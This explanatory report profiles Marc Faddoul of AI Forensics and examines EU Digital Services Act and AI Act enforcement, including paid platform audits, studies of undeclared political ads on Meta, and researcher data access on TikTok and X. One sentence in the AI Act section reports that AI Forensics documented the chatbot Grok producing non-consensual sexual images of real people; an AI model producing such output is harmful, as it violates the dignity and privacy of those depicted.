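# Marc Faddoul on holding algorithms to account under the EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

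## Who Marc Faddoul is, what he argues, and what the two laws require

Marc Faddoul is a computer scientist who directs AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that investigates the algorithms of social networks and chatbots from the outside. His field, algorithmic auditing, exists because a few companies use algorithms to decide what hundreds of millions of Europeans see online, and also hold most of the evidence about what those algorithms do. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets duties for online platforms and search engines, with the strictest for the largest. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for those who provide or use AI systems and models. Faddoul supports the DSA and has supplied evidence for its enforcement, but he thinks it will fall short unless independent investigators can also collect evidence without the companies' permission.

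Faddoul built algorithms before he investigated them. A conference biography, Nordiske Mediedager's *Marc Faddoul*, lists research at UC Berkeley and Facebook AI and work at two start-ups. In April 2025 he told a French parliamentary inquiry, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs* (2025), that he had done the Facebook work unpaid about seven years earlier, under a research partnership with Berkeley. He later directed Tracking Exposed, a project that Claudio Agosti had started in 2016 with help from Italian hacktivists to study platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Agosti and Faddoul founded AI Forensics in 2021, according to its *About Us* page, and it took over the older project's methods. Its staff run "sock puppets" (accounts that imitate a user), scrape what platforms display, and ask real users to donate records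 of what they saw.

Faddoul is a researcher, campaigner and adviser. According to IMS Luxembourg's *Marc Faddoul*, he advises bodies including the European Commission's expert committees and Arcom, the French media regulator. In a 2026 interview with Ströbele Romero, *We can have retaliation against us*, he said that regulators sometimes pay his organisation, AI Forensics, for specific requests. He also asked for more flexible public funding and for legal protection for people who investigate platforms. AI Forensics would benefit from both, so he has a stake in what he says regulators need.

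His early writing was about moderation, the removal or demotion of posts that break a platform's rules. In 2020, when the pandemic sent human moderators home and companies handed much of their work to software, he wrote *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* for the Brookings Institution. He thought the software was coping fairly well, but it missed meaning that depended on local context and worked worse in less widely spoken languages because there was less data to train it on. This assessment describes the systems of 2020 and should not be applied to today's. The article calls for a more participatory and decentralised model of moderation, and he later made decentralisation his main remedy for the problems of recommendation.

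### The case against engagement-driven recommendation

By 2023 he had come to see moderation as the smaller issue. On 13 March that year he testified under oath to a committee of inquiry on TikTok, whose hearings the French Sénat published as *La tactique TikTok* (2023). He told the senators that public debate focuses on which posts a company deletes and which users it blocks, which he described as only the visible part of the iceberg. A recommender system, the algorithm that chooses and orders what each user sees, determines whether each remaining post reaches a handful of people or several million. It can also bury a post that breaks no rule. He mentioned LGBT groups whose videos seemed to be recommended less, probably because they shared vocabulary with sexual content that moderators often remove.

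Faddoul told the committee that his team had studied the 2022 French presidential campaign and conservatively estimated that political videos on TikTok received one billion views. The same study found the far-right candidate Éric Zemmour over-represented in recommendations. Faddoul cautioned that Zemmour was getting heavy coverage in the ordinary media at the time, and that some users put his hashtag on unrelated videos to attract attention. So the finding does not by itself establish algorithmic amplification, the extra reach that content gains because a recommender system promotes it. To measure that, an investigator needs a baseline for what people would have seen under a different ranking.

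Faddoul argues that ranking systems favour extreme material for commercial reasons. Companies build their recommender systems to maximise engagement, meaning the time and reactions that users give. Provocative posts draw comments from both people who approve and people who are angry, and the system promotes these posts because comments keep people on the platform. Nobody has to intend a political result. He told the senators that people sometimes see intention where there is only venality, perhaps mixed with incompetence. He did acknowledge one kind of deliberate promotion. According to a leaked TikTok document, videos that employees had boosted by hand accounted for 1 to 2 per cent of views, though he had no proof that any of these videos were political.

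TikTok interested Faddoul as the purest case of the design. Facebook's early feed put five or six posts on a computer screen and let the user choose among them. TikTok shows one video at a time, so the user decides only whether to keep watching or swipe, and each decision indicates whether the system guessed right. Faddoul estimated one decision every five or ten seconds (360 to 720 an hour), and spoke of several hundred training signals an hour, perhaps a thousand, compared with about ten for YouTube. These are spoken estimates that count roughly one decision per video. Sihem Amer-Yahia, a computer scientist who testified beside him in 2025, listed other signals such systems collect, including likes, viewing time and the hour at which a user connects. When Faddoul first installed TikTok, the app took about half an hour to detect his interest in recommendation algorithms, because he had opened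 the comments under two videos in which creators complained about the algorithms. The contrast between platforms has since faded because, as Faddoul told the Assemblée nationale, they now copy one another's features.

The effects of such profiling on people are less settled. In 2025 Faddoul cited an AI Forensics study in which a user who followed videos about a break-up was shown content on depression, and then on suicidal thoughts, within half an hour. This shows that such a progression can happen, but not how many people experience it. Faddoul had earlier told the Sénat that the academic literature on filter bubbles is mixed, that social networks may well expose people to more varied information than a single partisan television channel does, and that radicalisation seems to concentrate among a vulnerable minority.

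His third step, from opaque systems to outside testing, rests partly on corporate secrecy and partly on the systems' unpredictability. He argued that even the engineers who write a recommender system cannot predict its behaviour, because it changes as users feed it data. The company knows how it built the system, but it would have to spend money to learn how the system affects public debate, and it mostly checks whether users stay engaged. An auditor therefore has little use for the source code and should study the system's output.

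After Russia's 2022 law against "disinformation" about the war in Ukraine, TikTok stopped showing Russian users any content from abroad, without announcing it. Faddoul's team discovered this by comparing what accounts in Russia and Ukraine received, and worked out that TikTok sorted users partly by where they had first opened the account. The case supports his argument because nobody could have found the restriction by reading TikTok's published policies. At the same hearing, he welcomed the DSA's promise of data for researchers but said it would not replace auditors who collect their own, if only because someone has to check that the official data are reliable.

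Although the inquiry was about TikTok, he asked the senators for rules that bind every platform. He said that addictive design, intrusive data collection and a bias towards sensational content are common to all of them, and that Twitter under Elon Musk showed more signs of deliberate political manipulation than TikTok did. TikTok differs from the others in its exposure to the Chinese state. Leaked documents had revealed instructions to censor references to Tiananmen Square, and he did not expect the company to stay impartial if China invaded Taiwan. Mickaël Vallet, the senator who chaired the inquiry, drew the opposite conclusion, telling the deputies two years later that a great merit of the Senate's report was showing that these companies cannot all be treated alike, given TikTok's closeness to Beijing. The DSA partly satisfies both men, because it places the same duties on all very large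 platforms and makes each one assess the risks specific to its own service.

### What the DSA requires

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. The Commission reviewed that threshold in November 2025 and found it well adapted, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator UKE.

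Article 34 makes these companies look for systemic risks, the society-wide harms that their services may cause. Under the text of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), they must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of the service, including its algorithmic systems. They must do so at least once a year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. The risks to cover include:

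- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, among them media pluralism and the rights of the child;
- harm to elections, civic debate and public security;
- gender-based violence, and damage to public health, to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being.

Faddoul likes the breadth of this list. He told Ströbele Romero that the notion of systemic risk makes the DSA one of the more flexible legal frameworks.

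Under Article 35, the companies must then reduce the risks they have found through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as testing and adapting their recommender systems. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. Faddoul told the senators in 2023 that, apart from the risk assessment, the DSA deals with moderation and much less with recommendation. This slightly understates the law's coverage of recommendation, but he is right that it prescribes no particular ranking. The company chooses the remedy, and the Commission has to show that it was inadequate.

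Article 37 also requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services on the audited matters in the previous twelve months, cannot serve for more than ten consecutive years, and cannot take a fee that depends on the result.

Article 39 requires a public, searchable archive of advertisements, called the ad repository. For each advertisement, it must include the content, the advertiser, who paid for it if that was someone else, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Entries must stay up until a year after the advertisement last ran. AI Forensics has used Meta's archive to trace pro-Russian political advertising.

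Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Under paragraph 4, a national regulator can approve someone as a "vetted researcher" and require the platform to give them internal data for studying systemic risks. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. Paragraph 12 covers data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts, and also applies to researchers at non-profit bodies.

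The Commission can also demand documents, inspect premises and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. But the routine evidence under all five articles depends in some way on the company, which writes the risk assessment, gives the auditor access, fills the archive and runs the interface from which researchers take their data. Faddoul demands independent collection to address this dependence.

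### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which developers build into chatbots and other products. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

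The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and the Commission can designate other models as well. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack. The evaluation must include "adversarial testing", in which the provider, or someone it engages, tries to make the model misbehave. AI Forensics' adversarial audits differ because they go ahead without the owner's cooperation. Neither article gives outside researchers a right to data like the one in Article 40 of the DSA.

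The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, amends the AI Act but not the DSA. For Faddoul's purposes, the main change is who supervises AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has exclusive charge of AI systems inside very large platforms and of those that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes some exceptions that stay with national authorities. The Commission also enforces the DSA's special duties for very large platforms, so it can now supervise a chatbot inside a social network under both laws. The amendment also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended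 this or failed to take adequate precautions. AI Forensics had documented such output from Grok, the chatbot on X. AKOS says the bans apply from 2 December 2026.

### Algorithmic pluralism

Faddoul sees a deeper problem that better oversight would not fix, which is that each company alone controls its ranking. Laure Miller, the rapporteur of the 2025 inquiry, suggested to the witnesses that regulation might be futile because the networks follow an economic logic and will always stay ahead of the regulator. Faddoul disagreed, saying the DSA had brought more transparency, though no systemic change. To achieve systemic change, he wants algorithmic pluralism, under which users choose among recommendation algorithms and third parties may supply them. His example was a TikTok feed run by the broadcaster Arte. This would require interoperability, meaning technical standards that let an outside service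 plug into the platform, and he wants the EU to impose it, as it did for messaging apps.

In 2021 Faddoul started YouChoose, a browser extension that offered alternative recommendations on YouTube. In September 2024 he co-signed *For Algorithmic Pluralism!*, an article in Le Monde that called for rules on social networks and generative AI like those that opened up telecommunications. The other signatories included the heads of Arte France and Radio France, two broadcasters that could one day supply alternative feeds.

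He also belongs to Free Our Feeds, a campaign to ensure that no one company controls the technology behind the social network Bluesky. At its launch in January 2025, the campaign aimed to raise $30 million over three years (Meyer, 2025, *Hollywood stars and top technologists want to billionaire-proof social media*). Some months later, Faddoul said it had raised about $250,000 (*Marc Faddoul, from Free Our Feeds, gives a talk at ATmosphere Conference*, 2025). Its first project was a second relay, the component that tells the rest of the network when someone posts. The newsletter Connected Places quotes an independent developer who already ran three relays and saw little value in using an alternative one.

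The main objection to pluralism, which Faddoul attributes to the platforms, is that interoperability is technically impossible. He responds with the example of Bluesky, where users already choose their own feed algorithm and outsiders write new ones. He concedes that interoperability conflicts with the platforms' business model, because they profit from controlling access to information and won't give up that control unless the law forces them to. He thinks only the EU's single market has enough influence to do this, and points to its success in imposing the USB-C charger.

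Bluesky shows that a platform can offer a choice of recommendation algorithms, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen at TikTok. Bluesky's engineers designed it to be open from the start, and at the time of Meyer's report it had some 27 million users worldwide, fewer than the 45 million in the EU alone that make a platform "very large" under the DSA. TikTok's recommendations depend on a private record of what each person watched and skipped. A rival feed from Arte would need some of that record to compete, and someone would have to decide how much of it users may share and on what terms. Amer-Yahia agreed with Faddoul that the technology works, but she told the deputies that a choice of algorithms is not enough by itself, because people also need an explanation they can understand, with examples, of what each one does.

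## Companies' own reports and paid audits, tested against advertising data

Faddoul distrusts what platforms report about themselves because of their incentives. Each company writes its own risk assessment, then picks and pays its auditor. It also has reason not to be frank, because it must spend money to reduce each risk it admits, and the Commission can use the admission against it. He also thinks companies moderate only as well as regulators force them to.

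AI Forensics put a version of this argument to the Commission while officials were drafting the detailed rules for Article 37 audits. It did so jointly with AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making. Faddoul's name does not appear on the published summary, AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*. The two organisations objected that only auditors hired by the platforms count as "independent" under the law. They expected the work to go to the largest consulting firms, which often lack expertise in human rights and might go easy on a client to keep a lucrative contract. They called this danger "audit capture", and warned that auditors who adopt their own methods and standards could end up "audit-washing" the platforms. They asked for:

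- fuller requirements for choosing competent auditors, and possibly more oversight of them;
- auditors to consider evidence from researchers whom no regulator has vetted;
- funding for non-profit auditors that does not depend on the platforms;
- a window for civil society organisations into how companies assess and reduce risks;
- stronger checks on what companies black out of published audit reports;
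- access for vetted researchers to the unredacted reports.

AlgorithmWatch, like AI Forensics, stood to gain from these requests. Their prediction about paid audits can now be compared with the first reports, which appeared in late 2024.

### What the paid auditors checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these reports. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and the accounting firm KPMG audited TikTok. The paper examined how each auditor tested compliance with the same three duties: to give users a choice of recommender system, not to show minors advertising based on profiling, and not to target advertising using sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

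Even EY's own tests differed between platforms. At YouTube, it inspected the recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the option existed and was easy to reach, which does not show that choosing it changes anything. KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence to determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audited period.

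The ban on profiled advertising to minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Meta's platforms, EY took this to mean the age the user had stated, so a child who lied about their age when opening an account would count as an adult. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no figure or method.

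Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted it could not verify something, while the other platforms passed despite comparable difficulties. TikTok's verdicts may therefore look worse than Meta's because its auditor was more demanding, rather than because TikTok complied less well.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* attributes part of the inconsistency to differing definitions. The DSA requires the choice of recommender system to be "directly and easily accessible" but does not define the phrase, so several companies gave auditors their own definitions. Pinterest's definition involved a pop-up and a setting one click away. Snap defined "easily accessible" as available to all users, and TikTok blacked out its definition in the public report. The institute considered YouTube's audit the most robust because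 its auditor, EY, had looked at results. The Facebook audit appeared to rest largely on documents, and X's auditor cut back its planned testing because the experts it needed were unavailable.

Documents are a weak basis for such an audit if the company's own explanations are unreliable. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study of the notes TikTok attaches to videos to explain why it recommended them. TikTok had put "You commented on similar videos" on 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

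Paid auditors have privileged access to a company's systems, staff and data, a large advantage that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics acknowledge. EY inspected YouTube's code, and Pinterest's auditor used code and model documentation to check that opting out of profiling affected the recommender system. An outside observer could see that the feed had changed but would struggle to establish that profiling had stopped. Paid auditors can also examine security, staffing and internal procedures, which are not visible in a feed. Solarova and colleagues, who run outside audits and want more of them, recommend using them to complement paid audits. They concede that outside audits often rely on simulated users who behave unlike real ones, and that other researchers have trouble replicating the results.

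The evidence for audit capture is weaker than the evidence for inconsistency. KPMG reached negative conclusions about a company that was paying it, and four reports from two firms are too few to show whether payment influenced the favourable ones. Solarova and colleagues also saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe some of the tests that seemed to be missing.

### Political advertising on Meta

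Advertising allows a more direct test, because Meta has published both its rules and the ads. At the time of the study, advertisers on Facebook and Instagram had to declare any ad about politics, elections or social issues. They could show such ads only in their country of residence, with a "paid for by" label. Meta was supposed to catch any ads that advertisers failed to declare.

*No Embargo In Sight* (Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, 2024) measured how often it did. Paul Bouchaud, a doctoral researcher in Paris who works with AI Forensics, did the research, and Faddoul co-wrote the report and helped label the ads. The study covered the 30 million ads that started running in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024. The team trained a language model to classify ads, based on their text, as political or not under Meta's definition. They trained it on over 3,000 hand-labelled ads in 14 languages,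 including Meta's published examples, ads naming politicians and parties, ads Meta had classed as political, and ordinary commercial ads.

The researchers set aside a tenth of the labelled ads to test the classifier, which achieved an F1 score of 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged ads that are political) and recall (the share of political ads that the classifier flags), so it is low if either is low. If both were 0.88, the classifier would find 88 of every 100 political ads, and 12 of every 100 ads it flagged would not be political.

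Bouchaud and colleagues estimated that advertisers had left 66 per cent of political ads undeclared, and that Meta had caught less than 5 per cent of those. On those figures, roughly 63 of every 100 political ads ran as ordinary advertising. Meta's catch rate was highest in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, at 22.8 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent in Hungary.

Meta also labelled the wrong ads as political. The researchers manually checked 100 ads per country that advertisers had not declared as political but Meta had then classed as such, and 60 per cent did not seem to fit Meta's definition. Advertisers were also confused about what counted as political, since fewer than half of the ads they had declared seemed to qualify. The researchers decided borderline cases in Meta's favour.

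The researchers then searched the undeclared ads for coordinated campaigns by linking texts that were copies, translations or rewordings of one another. One network promoted financial scams, and Meta had moderated less than 0.1 per cent of its cryptocurrency ads. Another belonged to Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for imitating the websites of news organisations. In August 2023, Meta had said the operation had a low impact on its platform. Bouchaud and colleagues found 3,826 Doppelgänger ads aimed at France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024, and Meta had moderated less than 20 per cent of them.

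The propagandists adapted quickly to the news. After Germany's governing coalition agreed in November 2023 to double military aid to Ukraine, the network ran 463 ads there in under three weeks. During the French farmers' protests in January 2024, it warned farmers about competition from Ukraine. Meta caught a larger share of the ads that mentioned Israel, 23 per cent in France and 37 per cent in Germany, but by then those ads had a combined reach of about 528,000 accounts.

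### How well the figures hold up

The main statistical worry is that political ads are rare, so even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. In the CNRS News interview *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks* (2024), Bouchaud said that about 2 per cent of the 30 million ads were political, or roughly 600,000. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the other 29.4 million, it would produce 294,000 false alarms, equal to almost half of the supposed political ads. The F1 score does not rule this out, because the hand-labelled sample contained a far larger share of political ads than the full set. AI Forensics' *Pro-Russian propaganda operation exploits Meta failures on political advertising* (2024), the press release for the report, mentions that the researchers calibrated the classifier's scores, or adjusted them to match real probabilities. This helps only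 if the adjustment reflects how rare political ads are in the full set.

False alarms, meaning commercial ads mistaken for political ones, would make Meta look worse than it was, since Meta was right not to label them. Suppose that half of the 66 undeclared ads in the example were really commercial. Meta would then have caught 3 of 33, or about 9 per cent, and the undeclared share would fall from 66 per cent to about half. The percentages therefore depend on the number of false alarms, but even in this case Meta would have missed about nine in ten undeclared political ads.

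Bouchaud's figures have changed and do not all agree. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024), a later paper on Meta's moderation in the same number of EU countries, puts the catch rate at 7.7 per cent, which would mean about 5 of the 66 ads instead of 3. In the CNRS interview, Bouchaud also spoke of 1,300 unidentified political ads a day across the 16 countries. That makes about 78,000 over two months, far short of the 570,000 implied by the other numbers in the same answer. If the lower figure is right, political ads were even rarer and false alarms matter more.

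Two simpler checks support the classifier's result. The dataset contained 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron, and Meta had caught 16.3 per cent of them. That is better than its overall rate, but these were among the easiest ads to find. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) reports that Meta had flagged as political only 300, or less than 3 per cent, of the ads the Bureau's journalists found.

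The finding that Meta mislabelled 60 per cent of the ads it caught has a different weakness. The researchers could download only an ad's text, but Meta also considers its pictures, video and landing page. An ad with a bland caption and a political image could therefore be counted as a mistake when Meta had labelled it correctly. The classifier may also have missed some political ads for the same reason.

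Bouchaud and colleagues explain in a footnote that they calculated the reach of 38 million by adding up the reach of every ad, so an account that saw five ads counts five times. The press release incorrectly describes this figure as "38 million users". AI Forensics' *No Embargo In Sight* (2024), the project's web page, attributes the figure to four countries, while the report attributes it only to France and Germany. The report's summary gives a total of more than 3,800 "pages" (the Facebook accounts that publish ads), while its body gives a total of 3,826 ads. These are different measures, though the totals may be close because the network often used a page once and then abandoned it.

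Meta may also have done more than the catch rate suggests, because it can remove an ad for breaking other rules without classing it as political. DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024) reports that researchers found more than 500 of the operation's ads and that Meta typically removed the ads and pages within one day. AI Forensics itself warned in a later report that the text of removed ads can disappear from the archive, so a study like this one could miss some of the ads Meta caught. But an ad can reach a large audience in a day, and Meta reviews ads before it runs them.

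### Meta's response and the Commission's case

In the press release, Faddoul accused Meta of "not taking effective action" against operations that others had repeatedly exposed. Meta defended itself by saying that the operation persuaded few people, and in May 2024 it called Doppelgänger "crude and largely ineffective" at building real audiences (Dawn, 2024). Both sides could be right, because reach measures how many accounts saw an ad, not whether anyone believed it.

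Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind the campaign, partly support Meta. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) uses the files to estimate that over 8,000 ads produced about 123,000 clicks in the EU, or some 15 per ad. It also estimates that Meta earned at least $338,000 from the ads after the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023, so Meta was selling advertising to a sanctioned company even if the propaganda failed.

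The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, 13 days after AI Forensics published its report. The Commission suspected breaches of duties on deceptive advertising, disinformation campaigns and coordinated fake accounts, among other matters, according to the announcement carried by EUbusiness. AI Forensics stresses on its project page that the case followed its report. Bouchaud had informed the Commission of the findings, but the Commission also drew on other public reports and its own analysis, so the timing does not prove that the report caused the case. Meta replied that it had a "well-established process for identifying and mitigating risks", according to Euronews' *An EU Commission probe into Facebook and Instagram's handling* (2024).

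The pro-Russian ads continued after the case opened. In AI Forensics' *Pro-Russian Ads Campaigns Approved by Meta* (2024), Bouchaud and a colleague at CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates disinformation, documented at least 275 more ads from 1 to 27 May. The ads had a combined reach of 3.1 million accounts, and the campaign had spread to Italy and Poland. Some advertisers put stray dots and spaces inside words such as "leader", apparently to evade automatic checks, but the researchers' automated search still found the ads.

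More than two and a half years later, the Commission has not issued a final decision. On 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding on scam advertising in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It concluded that millions of deceptive ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU, and that Meta had neither assessed the risk adequately nor done enough to reduce it. Meta "firmly" rejects this, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now reply in writing, and the Commission can fine it if it confirms the finding. The finding does not cover the pro-Russian political ads.

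The Commission's criticism of Meta bears on Faddoul's complaint about self-reporting. According to the Commission, Meta had identified the risk of scam ads, which remained largely unchanged across its first four annual risk assessments. The Commission objects that the company analysed the risk poorly, overlooking tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and failed to learn from one year to the next. An outside check on the ads can reveal this kind of failure even when the company's report mentions the right risk.

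Meta has since announced, in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), that it would stop accepting political ads in the EU from October 2025. It blamed the "operational challenges and legal uncertainties" of a new EU regulation on political advertising. Under the ban, advertisers no longer declare political ads, but Meta still needs to detect undeclared ones. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports research showing that Meta and TikTok repeatedly sold political ads during Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* reports that in Hungary's election the same year, Meta often acted reasonably quickly against individual ads, but researchers saw no sign that it connected identical videos or linked a new page to the one it had just shut down.

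All these studies of Meta's ads depended on an archive that Meta built. Bouchaud and colleagues credit the company with a "diligent implementation" of Article 39, and note that X's archive did not include the content of ads. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for that archive's shortcomings, according to PPC Land's *EU catches Meta letting under 13s slip through on Instagram and Facebook*. Faddoul said of the new transparency rules that without them "we would not have had access to the data". His best-documented case against Meta is therefore also evidence that compulsory disclosure can work. But the archive has gaps. The researchers in Hungary could not see when Meta had classified an ad as political, so they could not work out how long it had run unchecked.

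## Getting data from platforms, with and without their permission

The ad repository covers only advertising, so researchers in the EU who want to study ordinary posts and the recommender systems that distribute them must either use Article 40 of the DSA or collect the data themselves. When Faddoul welcomed Article 40 before the French Senate in March 2023, officials had not yet settled how it would work. According to the Sénat transcript, he complained that the text did not specify what data the platforms would have to provide. AI Forensics was campaigning for data on what he called "reach", meaning how many users a piece of content could reach and what kind of people they were. Such data would show, for example, who had received a piece of foreign propaganda. He predicted that auditors would still need to collect their own data, if only to check the official data, and that prediction can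 now be tested.

### The two routes in Article 40

In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act (detailed rules that supplement a law) on how vetted researchers obtain internal data under paragraph 4, such as records of which posts users have reported. Its application portal opened on 28 October. Two researchers who applied that day describe the process in Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don’t succeed*. It works roughly as follows:

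1. A researcher describes the project, the data it needs and how the team will protect them. The project must study a systemic risk in the EU or a platform's efforts to reduce one.
2. The researcher applies to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The researcher's own regulator can only give an opinion.
3. The regulator in the platform's country decides, normally within 80 working days. For most very large platforms, this is the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
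4. If the regulator approves the request, the platform must supply the data, and the researchers may have to negotiate a contract with it.

The law sets out no vetting process for access to public data under paragraph 12, as the legal scholar Daphne Keller explains in *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Researchers must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and use only what their project requires. Their research must also concern a systemic risk.

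Platforms usually comply with paragraph 12 by offering a research API, an interface through which a researcher's software can request data. Each platform decides who may use its API. The article does not mention scraping, but Keller points out that the Commission has twice named it as a form of access that platforms must allow, in binding commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress and in preliminary findings against X. The Commission will not settle individual disputes and looks only for systematic breaches.

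### What researchers have received

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026, almost four months after they applied, because it failed five of seven criteria. One failure was clerical, as the documents meant to prove the team members' eligibility were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Others were more serious, including weak justifications for the data and time periods requested. The two researchers accept much of the blame. They also defend the strict safeguards, because the data could expose some of Europe's worst vulnerabilities. The refusal shows how much legal work an application requires, though a single early case does not show that the route has failed.

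*TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an AI Forensics report that Faddoul did not co-write, describes a 2025 test of access with the platform's permission. The team had a list of about 260,000 videos from users who had donated their TikTok records, and asked the API for details of each one. It returned nothing for 70,239 of them and gave no reason. The researchers had to scrape TikTok's public pages to find out whether those videos still existed. About 36 per cent of the missing videos were no longer public. The team recovered about 12,000 others by repeating the requests in different batches, because a deleted video could stop the API from returning others in the same batch. The remaining 32,000 or so, one in eight of the original list, were public but unavailable through the API.

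The team had confirmed only about 19,000 of these with individual requests when it stopped to write the report, so the fully checked share is closer to one in fourteen. Individual requests had recovered very few videos, though, and the final figure would probably have been close to one in eight. Almost 10,000 of the missing videos were advertisements. Some came from Canadian accounts, which TikTok's documentation says the API excludes. But the API also omitted TikTok's own videos, including one with over 30 million views in which the company's chief executive responded to a proposed US ban. TikTok saw the report in advance and agreed to a meeting, but gave no public explanation.

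The result supports Faddoul's prediction, since the researchers could not have measured the gap without scraping, but his own organisation ran the test. Independent evidence comes from *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), by Bekavac and Mayer of the University of St. Gallen. The study is the source of the widely repeated claim that research APIs miss about 50 per cent of posts on Instagram's Explore feed and 25 per cent on TikTok's For You feed.

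Both figures come from a single test account on each platform. The Instagram account ran from July to November 2024, around the US election, and the TikTok account ran in January and February 2025, before the German election. Both interacted mainly with political content and together collected over 4,000 posts. The researchers then looked for the same posts through the official APIs. TikTok videos have an identification number that works both on the platform and in the API. Meta uses different identifiers in its research tool, so the researchers had to match Instagram posts by automated searches and by hand.

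The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta has since changed. During the collection period, researchers could get full data only on accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49 per cent of the posts came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current threshold would exclude only 2.5 per cent of the same posts, although other restrictions still apply. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) repeated the 50 per cent figure in the present tense four months after the latest change.

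Removed or private videos could account for most of the 25 per cent gap for TikTok. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the videos again on 4 March 2025, users or TikTok had removed 23 per cent of them or made them private. The loss still matters for research on elections, because only 54 per cent of the political posts remained online, compared with 79 per cent of the others. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that has disappeared from the API, so those who comply lose the posts that would show what TikTok removed.

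The gaps in supporting data seem more lasting. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 pieces of information to the user's browser, but its research API provided only 100 of them. The names of some missing fields suggest that Meta had restricted a post's distribution or detected AI-generated content. Neither company documents these fields, so researchers partly have to guess what they mean. If the names are accurate, researchers lack direct evidence of how the platforms promote or demote posts. Faddoul considers promotion and demotion more important than deletion.

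The conditions of access also give companies some control over the research. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that TikTok makes civil society researchers work inside its own computing environment, where it audits every script and lets them export only aggregated results. These researchers therefore have to show TikTok what they are looking for.

In 2025 Faddoul told the Assemblée nationale that AI Forensics could not have carried out some of its recent studies without the DSA's access rules. He said TikTok was neither among the best nor the worst at complying, and complained that it did not provide the subtitles his team needed to analyse what was said in videos. The APIs supply view counts, but these only partly meet his 2023 request for data on reach because they do not show who the viewers were.

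### The fine on X

X is the only platform that the Commission has fined over researcher access. The fine, issued in December 2025, was €120 million, of which €40 million was for this breach, according to Stravato Emes. The rest was for X's ad archive and its misleading blue checkmarks. X's terms of service banned scraping. For five months after the duty to give researchers access took effect, X also had no defined way to assess their applications and approved none, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications.

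The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix its ad archive and researcher access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. On 15 July 2026 the EU announced that it had accepted X's proposed remedies, Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports. Whether the remedies work will depend on how many researchers X now admits and what data it gives them. X has also challenged the fine in court. In September the United States asked to intervene on X's side, and the EU replied that it was "ready to defend" the penalty, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

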